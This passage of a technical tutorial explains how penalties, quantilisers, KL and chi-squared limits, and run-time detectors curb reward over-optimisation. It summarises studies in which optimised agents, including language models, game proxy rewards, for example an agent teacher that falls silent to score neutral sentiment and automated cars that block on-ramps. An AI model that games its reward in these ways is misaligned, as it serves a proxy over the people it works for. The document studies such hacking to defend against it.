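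$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] + \text{optimisation error}.$$

A valid penalty keeps $\iota_h$ between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$, so the first part can't be positive. The optimisation error can't be positive either, because the agent always takes the action with the highest lowered value. This leaves

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

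The limit depends only on the penalties along the best policy's path. If that path has 20 steps with a penalty of 0.1 at each, the agent loses at most 4 points, even if the penalty elsewhere is 10.

If the best path runs through poorly covered states, the limit is loose, and often no method could do much better. Jin and colleagues prove that no method could for problems that are linear in known features, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2021 proof by Zanette in which the best outcome is at one leaf of a binary tree. Unless the records cover every reachable state, the number of samples required for $H$ steps grows as $2^H$, or about a million for 20 steps.

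### Where the premise fails

The theorem assumes that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function. If the robot has records of clearing away 10,000 jigsaws at one proxy point per piece, it will estimate the proxy very accurately and its penalty will be tiny. The theorem then guarantees a high proxy score, which is of no use to the family. The guarantee applies to the true reward only if the penalty also covers the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

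The penalty also has to be large enough everywhere. Jin and colleagues prove that a multiple of the width from the previous section is large enough when rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. When a neural network learns the features, the width can be far too small, as it was for the jigsaw piece. An ensemble's disagreement can also be far too small when its members share an error.

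One such mistake is enough to break the guarantee. An option C with a score of 6, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a true reward of 0 would beat both A and B at every penalty weight, so raising the weight would not help. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because an agent that searches many options for a high score with low uncertainty will tend to find the ones like C.

### Setting the weight without the true reward

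Jin and colleagues' theorem does specify a weight,

$$k = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $K$ the number of recorded episodes, $\xi$ the permitted chance of failure and $c$ an unspecified constant. With 10 features, 20 steps, 500 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about $780c$. Suppose $c = 1$ and each type of state has its own feature. A type that appeared in all 500 episodes would have a width of 0.045 and so a penalty of 35, when a whole episode can pay at most 20. Every option would end up with a value of zero. The theorem is a guide to how the penalty should vary between states, but not to its size.

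Standard language model training penalises the policy by $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference policy. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ as the adversary's penalty coefficient. This leaves one fewer setting to choose, but they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

Experimenters usually try several weights and keep the best. That requires a measure of true performance, which a simulator or an answer key can provide. No such measure is available in a family's home, so the robot's designers would have to use a sample of human judgements instead. Where people can score outcomes directly, the designers can divide each overestimate by the stated uncertainty and use a high percentile of the results as the weight. For example, if the 95th percentile over 200 judged cases is 2.3, a weight of 2.3 makes the lowered score no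 higher than the human score in 95% of those cases. Some of the cases should be ones the optimised policy chose, because selection favours overrated options. The designers should repeat the check after changing the weight, since the policy will then choose differently.

Even without labels, calculating the weight at which a decision would change is useful. Suppose any weight between 0.5 and 3 seems defensible. If the choice between A and B switches within that range, it depends on a number that nobody knows, and the robot has good reason to ask. If it switched at a weight of 8, the exact value would hardly matter.

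### An experiment with a fixed pricing record

Rawat compared several offline learners on a pricing problem. A shop had 30 units of perishable stock to sell over 20 periods, at prices from 1 to 10, while demand moved randomly between four levels. Each unsold unit cost the shop $2. The learners trained on 500 episodes from a sensible but noisy pricing policy. Rawat tested them on 1,000 episodes and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

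| Method | Treatment of actions missing from the record | Share of best possible return |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | No adjustment | 24.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | Never uses their estimated values in training | 91.8% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Excludes actions that the record makes unlikely | 92.0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Lowers their estimated values | 92.6% |
| Imitation | Copies the recorded policy | 96.8% |

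Conservative Q-learning is the method closest to the penalties above. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method adds this term to its training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{recorded}})\Big).$$

If three actions all have an estimated value of 2, the bracket equals 1.10. If the estimate for one unrecorded action rises to 5, the bracket grows to 3.09, so training pushes that estimate back down. The published theorem for this method limits the policy's average value, not the value of every action, so it is weaker than Jin and colleagues' premise.

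The unpenalised learner failed because it kept choosing actions whose values it had overestimated, then built those overestimates into its values for earlier steps. The size of the failure also partly reflects the experiment's design, because Rawat deliberately trained this learner without a *target network* (a slowly updated copy of the value network that steadies learning) but gave one to conservative Q-learning.

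Imitation also beat all three conservative methods, because the recorded policy was already close to the best possible. When Rawat made 90% of the recorded prices random, imitation still reached 95 to 97% of the best return, and conservative and implicit Q-learning stayed near 92%. The batch-constrained learner fell to 25.6%, because almost every price was now common enough in the record to pass its filter. When the charge for unsold stock was much higher, such as $10 a unit, every method reached only about half of the best return. The experiment used the true rewards, so it shows what happens when an agent misjudges unrecorded actions, but not what happens when its reward is wrong.

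### Penalising only unsupported tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, applied the idea to language models that train against a learned proxy. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the reward model's own training data. A token counts as supported if this predictor gives it a probability above zero. Since a neural network gives every token some probability, any practical version needs a cut-off. The method assigns an unsupported token the lowest value possible,

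$$Q_{\min} = \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward, and calculates the values of supported tokens in the usual way. Dai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. A general penalty on uncertainty can miss that policy because it also changes the scores of familiar responses.

The researchers trained a gold reward model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 comparisons and used it to relabel 30,000 cases. They fitted proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters to those labels, then optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model against each one. The proxies agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons that involved only supported tokens, but on 58.1% of those with unsupported tokens (guessing would score 50%). Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so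 some of this drop may come from stronger optimisation rather than from the tokens.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with five others, including the minimum and variance rules applied to ensembles of four reward models. With most of the alternatives, the proxy score rose while the gold score eventually fell, and the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply. With their method, the gold score kept rising for all three proxies and ended highest. However, the gold model is more consistent than human judges would be. The method also does not fully cover unfamiliar prompts, for which there may be no supported response to choose.

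### A penalty for choosing among sampled answers

A designer can apply pessimism without retraining the policy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers to each question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and chose between them with a reward model. They also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. Its prediction error should be larger for unusual answers, so they subtracted this error from the reward. The method needs only two extra network evaluations per answer, which can run in parallel with the reward model.

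The small network learned only from the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on new GSM8K questions, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 512 samples.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
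|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best number of samples before falling to 71.5%. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell by only 1.5 points. On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose scores were evidently reducing accuracy. The penalty therefore limited the damage on unfamiliar questions, but accuracy there remained low.

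Yu and colleagues also varied the balance between reward and penalty on GSM8K, from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). Final accuracy was 72.5% at 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. Accuracy changed little between 0.6 and 0.8, but finding that range required an answer key. When the small network learned to predict the features of a random network instead, no setting gave more than 74.9%. Larger predictors that matched the reward model's features more closely did slightly worse, probably because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

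Some of the improvement from the penalty may come from a preference for the usual format. In one published example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A preference for the usual format would help less on tasks where a bad answer can look normal.

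### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no reward model whose scores a designer could lower. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) instead train several policies on separate parts of the data. They combine these policies cautiously by correcting their probabilities to a common scale, taking the lowest one for each answer, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

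Suppose one policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and no correction is needed. The minimums for the two answers are 0.2 and 0.4, so the combined policy chooses the first answer a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time. Full-length answers have too many possible texts to sum the minimums over, so the method draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the answer's minimum divided by that policy's probability for it. In the example, it accepts 60% of draws. If the minimums summed to 0.05, it would need 20 draws on average to accept one answer, so slow sampling is a sign that the policies disagree.

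Barla and colleagues prove that the amount of data required depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every policy. The result holds even if the designer doesn't know how the answers in the data were produced. The proof treats prompts and answers as separate entries in a finite table, so it does not cover generalisation by neural networks. In practice, the method improved on ordinary direct preference optimisation for models with 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters. Since all the policies start from the same model, they can still share its mistakes.

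### Sparing promising unfamiliar actions

Penalising every unfamiliar action also suppresses better actions that are missing from the data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to separate good unfamiliar actions from bad ones. They add noise to an action and reconstruct it with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise. The method treats the action as unfamiliar if the reconstruction error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

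A second model then predicts the state the action would lead to. The method lowers the action's value if that state is unfamiliar or looks worse than the state the best familiar action would produce. Otherwise, it adds a bonus based on how much better the predicted state looks. On a standard set of offline benchmarks, the method matched or beat earlier methods, especially where the recorded behaviour was poor.

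Those benchmarks use the correct reward, and the selective rule is risky without a correct reward. When the robot puts a jigsaw in the cupboard, it leaves the table empty, which is a familiar state with a high proxy value, so the rule would give this action a bonus. The rule also relies on the second model to predict the outcome of an action that the first model classifies as unlike the training data. A designer who doubts the proxy should exempt actions from the penalty only when there is separate evidence about their true value.

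### Signs of too much or too little pessimism

When the penalty is too small, the proxy score keeps rising while human judgements or test results get worse. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent sign was that accuracy fell as the number of sampled answers grew. Other warning signs need no labels. The agent may select options that are much more uncertain than those it rejects, a language model may use more and more unsupported tokens, or the estimates may include impossible values. For example, Rawat's shop could never take more than $300 for 30 units at a top price of $10, so any higher estimate must be wrong.

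When the penalty is too large, the agent does little beyond what is already in the data. Rawat tried penalty weights of 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 for conservative Q-learning and kept 0.1, because larger ones made the learner repeat the recorded action in most states. If a penalised agent does no better than imitation, it is therefore worth checking whether the penalty is too large. Under the variance rule, an effective reward below every ensemble member's score is also a sign that the penalty is too large.

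Excessive pessimism can also make an agent reject a good action. In another of Rawat's examples, the data included no engine replacements at high mileage, where replacement was the right choice. Conservative Q-learning estimated the value of replacement at −2.78, when the true value was 4.31, so it kept the old engine. The unpenalised learner made the same choice because it left the missing value at zero. The missing data caused the mistake, and the penalty moved the estimate further from the true value.

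An agent can show signs of too much caution and too little at the same time. If the robot refuses to touch a red mug but confidently clears away a jigsaw, raising the weight would make it more timid about mugs, and lowering it would make it more reckless with jigsaws. Its designers need to correct the reliability estimate before they adjust the weight.

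## Keeping behaviour close to a trusted policy

Subtracting uncertainty from a score works only with a good uncertainty estimate, which the designers of the table-clearing robot may not have. They may instead have a *reference policy*, a way of clearing tables whose results they have seen and accept, such as an experienced cleaner's habits. They can then let the robot optimise the proxy but limit how far its behaviour departs from the cleaner's. The limit depends only on how unusual the robot's behaviour is compared with the cleaner's, so the designers don't have to estimate how reliable each score is.

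### Limits on action probabilities

The usual penalty in language model training, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_0$, is one such limit. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty is $\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat R(s,a)/\beta}$. Suppose that under $\pi_0$ the cleaner puts away a half-finished jigsaw once in 1,000 times, and the proxy scores this 10 points above leaving it. With $\beta=5$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$, so the cleaner puts the jigsaw away 0.7% of the time. If the difference is 300 points, the factor is $e^{60}$ and the cleaner will almost certainly put it away. To keep the probability under 1%, the designers would need a $\beta$ of about 130, but then a real improvement worth 1 point would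 change the odds by less than 1%.

The *chi-squared divergence* is much stricter about rare actions:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

Making the robot certain to clear the jigsaw adds 6.9 to the KL divergence but 999 to the chi-squared divergence. With a chi-squared penalty of weight 1, the robot clears the jigsaw 0.6% of the time if doing so earns 10 points, and 15% of the time if it earns 300. That is still too often, but the probability grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

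Either penalty becomes infinite if the robot does something the reference policy never does. Some other measures of distance lack this property. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a limit on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.05, an agent can move 5 percentage points of probability onto the action with the highest proxy reward, even if the reference policy would never take it.

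### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit with a simpler guarantee, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A *$q$-quantiliser* ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random, with probability proportional to how often the reference policy takes it. It imitates the reference policy when $q=1$, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

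Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantiliser does. The kept actions have a total probability of $q$, so rescaling them to sum to one divides each by $q$. The other actions get zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. Therefore $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that an action does, then

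$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

If the cleaner ruins something worth 50 points at one table in 1,000, the expected harm is 0.05 points per table. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ then ruins something at no more than one table in 100, so its expected harm is at most 0.5 points per table. This holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest, in which case a robot that maximised the proxy could lose 50 points at every table. Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same cap on harm scores higher on the proxy.

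The bound applies to a single choice, so a robot that samples separately from the top tenth of actions at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly when they choose repeatedly. One remedy is to rank complete episodes instead of single actions.

The proof also requires that harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens when the proxy omits benefits as well as harms. Suppose the omitted reward averages at least $-k$ under the reference policy and never exceeds $m$. The quantiliser's omitted reward then averages at least

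$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,m.$$

With $k=0.05$ and $q=0.1$, this is −0.5 if there are no hidden benefits but −9.5 if they can reach 1 point. For example, nine tenths of the cleaner's methods might each bring a hidden benefit of 1, while the tenth that scores highest on the proxy does a hidden harm of 9.5. The cleaner's hidden effects average only −0.05, but the quantiliser uses just the harmful methods. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

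Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated games where maximising the proxy went wrong. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers trained on the highest-scoring human games beat the maximisers in all three. They did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, at $q=0.01$, but somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in pinball. The quantilisers could only approximate the policy in the proof, because they were neural networks trained on samples, and the top 1% of 3,835 hopping games is only about 38 games.

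### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

An agent can stay close to its reference policy at every step and still reach very different states. Suppose the robot works beside a jigsaw, and at each step the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of knocking it to the floor. The proxy rewards speed, so optimisation raises this chance to 1%. The chi-squared divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.08. Over 100 steps, however, the chance that the jigsaw is knocked to the floor rises from 10% to 63%. The average share of time that the robot spends in states where the jigsaw is on the floor rises from 5% to 37%, and the chi-squared divergence between the two state distributions is 2.2.

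The alternative is to limit divergence between *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward emphasised the price of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, for any penalty in a very broad class of penalties on action distributions, there is an environment where the penalised score rises while the true reward falls. A language model that writes one answer to one prompt is an exception because the two kinds of divergence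 are equal, but they expect this to stop being true for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *$r$-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when all the cars drive as humans do. Automated cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

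The definition allows a proxy to be wildly wrong in states that the reference policy rarely visits, and the theorem limits the damage. Let $J(\pi,R)$ be a policy's average reward over its occupancy measure, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R^*)-J(\pi_0,R^*)}{\sigma_{R^*}} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_0,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

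To prove the theorem, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them $\hat z$ and $z$. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is $\hat z - rz$, which has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\mu_{\pi_0}$ to $\mu_\pi$ changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat z] - r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the result.

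With $r=0.8$ and a divergence of 0.25, the square-root term is $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least $(0.4-0.3)/0.8=0.125$. If the proxy reward has risen by only 0.2, the true reward may have fallen.

The theorem implies a penalty of $\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the root of the divergence, so designers need to know $r$. They can estimate it by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, which is easier than judging states nobody has reached. But allowing only changes that the theorem guarantees are safe may prevent any improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where a better policy exists but the right-hand side of the theorem's bound never rises above zero.

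Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so the method trains a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the optimised policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The discriminator estimates how many times more often the optimised policy visits each state-action pair than the reference policy does, and the method lowers the reward accordingly. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage caused by lockdowns. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one served as the true reward.

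| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL limit on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared limit on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
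| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Every limit prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Limiting occupancy instead of actions made a large difference for glucose. Using chi-squared instead of KL made a small difference in every task, and on the language model that difference was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL limit. The chi-squared limit on occupancy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures overstate how well every method performs, because the researchers chose each penalty weight by the true reward it produced.

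### Choosing among sampled answers

Designers can also apply a chi-squared limit without retraining the policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The chance of returning any given answer is at most $N$ times the model's usual chance of writing it, so picking the best of 10 has the same cap on harm as a quantiliser with $q=0.1$. The cap rises with $N$, and Huang and colleagues prove that performance can fall once $N$ passes a critical value.

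Their own method draws answers from the model and accepts some at random, favouring those with higher scores. Under a chi-squared penalty, the ideal weight for an answer is proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Answers 1 and 11 points above the threshold get weights in the ratio 1 to 11, whereas a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ gives a ratio of about 1 to 22,000. On GSM8K, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, picking the highest-scoring of $N$ answers improved accuracy at first, then reduced it as $N$ grew. Accuracy did not decline with the chi-squared method, because extra samples eventually stopped raising the proxy score.

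How good the answer can be depends on how well the reference policy covers a target policy. Huang and colleagues measure this coverage by $1+\chi^2$ between the two policies, which is the square of Tang and colleagues' coefficient. If the reference policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, this measure is 100 for a policy that always gives that answer. With a root-mean-square proxy error of 0.05, there are cases where every method falls short of such a policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{100\times0.05^2}=0.125$, however many answers it samples.

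### When the reference policy is an imitation

Designers can't write down everything a cleaner would do, so the reference policy is often a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show how much this weakens a KL limit. Suppose cleaners never put away half-finished jigsaws, but the recordings used for training contain no jigsaws, and the imitator gives putting one away a probability of 1%. The cleaners' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, so by the usual measure it imitates them very well. Yet a KL limit of 4.6 from the imitator would let the robot put away every jigsaw, even though the robot's divergence from the cleaners would be infinite.

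A careful imitator has to hedge like this in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable description of the people it imitates and gives more weight to shorter descriptions. One such description is "act as in the recordings until the first jigsaw appears, then maximise the proxy". It fits the recordings as well as the same description without the last clause, so no amount of recorded data without jigsaws is evidence against it. If the clause adds 20 bits, the longer description gets about a millionth of the weight, and the robot can follow it indefinitely with a total divergence of about 14. Extra recordings help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

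Nobody can build that imitator, so the paper also reports an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens and had a fixed total KL budget. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, silence was the likely continuation, so it added almost no further divergence. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less reliably. A language model acting as judge preferred the original model's teaching to the agents' 85 to 89% of the time.

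A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring the student, but they couldn't check this against the training data. The result also comes from one model on one task, and the failure was only bad teaching. Still, it gives designers a good reason to limit the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token, because a small average can add up to a large total over a long episode.

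Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help, introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.4. Barla and colleagues' combined policy also takes minimums, but rescales them to sum to one, so it never asks for help. As long as the set includes the true demonstrator, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrator. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues could not test this remedy because they had no practical way to approximate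 it.

### Closeness to the policy and closeness to the data

Even an exact reference policy may include actions that are missing from the reward model's training data. Suppose 20% of the cleaner's work involves objects missing from that data. The robot could then work only on those objects with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 1.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, both of which are modest. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ could also take all its actions from that 20%.

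*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staying closer to the reference policy can make later reward hacking worse. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the proxy reward exceeded the true reward, each taken relative to its starting value. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the least to the most conservative setting. They fitted a three-parameter curve to these results and recommended keeping the setting below 1.08. Because the curve has as many parameters as there are data points and passes exactly through them, the fit is no evidence for its shape or for that threshold.

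The measurements also conflict with Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that conservative training pushes answers away from the reward models' training data. The distance they measured fell slightly, from 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement within the ensemble rose from 1.80 to 2.09. So this experiment does not show that staying close to the policy moves answers away from the data, though it may be a case where the reward models disagreed even about answers close to their training data.

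The damage measure is doubtful. In the least conservative run, the gap between proxy and true reward fell as low as −3 million, probably because the method divided by a starting accuracy of zero. The measure doesn't count negative gaps, which may explain why this run seemed to do the least damage. Runs with a more conservative first stage of training also had a larger penalty in the second, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The 20% calculation is a better reason for designers to check coverage separately.

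### Signs that a limit is failing

The most direct check is to have people compare the optimised policy's results with the reference policy's. If the proxy score has risen but people prefer the reference policy's results, the agent is reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Other signs can be found without judging quality. An agent may use most of its KL budget in the first few steps and then settle into something simple and repetitive, like the silent teacher. A discriminator may easily distinguish the states the two policies visit even though their action probabilities look almost the same. If a quantiliser causes harm at more than $1/q$ times the reference policy's rate, it is probably imitating that policy poorly or applying the limit repeatedly.

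The reference policy's rate of harm also needs checking, because the guarantee allows the quantiliser's rate to be up to $1/q$ times as high. If the reference policy has ruined nothing at 1,000 tables, its true rate could still be 0.3%, and a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ could then ruin something at up to 3% of tables.

### Choosing between a limit and an uncertainty penalty

A limit is the better choice when designers have a policy with a good record in the situations the agent will face and suspect that the proxy has errors their uncertainty estimate would miss. Option C from the previous section was worthless but scored highest at every penalty weight. If the reference policy chooses it one time in 1,000, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ chooses it at most one time in 100.

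An uncertainty penalty is better than a limit on departures from the reference policy when that policy is poor or the task calls for something new. The limit applies equally whether or not the proxy is reliable for the new behaviour. It would hold the robot back from a much better way of stacking plates even if thousands of human judgements supported that method, whereas an accurate uncertainty estimate would let the robot use it. When designers have both a trusted policy and a tested uncertainty estimate, they can subtract the uncertainty from the proxy reward and then limit how far the robot departs from the trusted policy to raise the adjusted reward.

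Neither method is enough when the robot first encounters a jigsaw if the cleaner never encountered one and the proxy's uncertainty estimate is no higher for a jigsaw than for a mug. The reference policy's behaviour around the jigsaw is then also an extrapolation, and a tighter limit only makes the robot follow that behaviour more closely.

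## Choosing and calibrating a run-time detector

A robot that has never seen a jigsaw has to recognise that it is unfamiliar before picking up the first piece. A *detector* scores how unfamiliar each input or stretch of behaviour is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Unlike a reliability estimate used in training, it runs while the robot works in a family's home, so it has to be fast, and every false alarm interrupts somebody. Its builder has to choose what to monitor, how to score it, how to combine scores over time and where to set the threshold.

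### What to monitor

A detector could monitor the camera image, the policy's internal representation of it, the policy's action probabilities, the gap between the predicted and actual next state, or a window of several seconds of behaviour. A detector that monitors the image would probably detect a jigsaw. The internal representation is smaller and easier to model, but it may not distinguish a jigsaw piece from a coaster if training never required it to. Action probabilities can show that the policy is uncertain, but a policy can also assign high probability to a wrong action. Prediction errors reveal a slippery floor or a worn joint but probably not a jigsaw, because its pieces move like any other small objects.

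*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these options on a surgical robot, partly in simulation and partly on hardware. The table shows how many failures of three kinds each detector caught. The image-based detectors used a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Failure | Current observation | Spread of the policy's sampled actions | Window of images plus commands |
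|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the lens (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Insecure grip on a needle | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Frozen camera | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A frozen camera repeats an ordinary image, so no single frame looks odd. The window detector could compare the unchanging image with the commands to move, and a version without the commands caught only 2 of 10 such faults. Huang, Cai and colleagues add that a simple dedicated check may be enough for a fault like this, which is good advice for any fault the builder can anticipate. Camera position also mattered, as the window detector caught 95.6% of all 320 failures with a wrist camera but only 46.2% with a fixed one.

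### Turning observations into a score

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a case lies from the average of the familiar cases, allowing for how their features vary together. If $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features, the score of a case $x$ is

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the robot measures each object's weight and width in standard deviations from the average, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. With $\lambda=0$, an object that is 2 units heavier and 2 units wider than average scores about 4. One that is 2 units heavier and 2 units *narrower* scores 80, although neither measurement is remarkable alone. The score assumes that familiar cases form a single cloud, so it has the same blind spot for a jigsaw piece coded halfway between mugs and plates as the single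 normal distribution fitted earlier.

*Ensemble dynamics error* measures surprise about what happened next. The builder trains $M$ networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, draws $K$ predictions $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ from each, and keeps the smallest squared error:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2.$$

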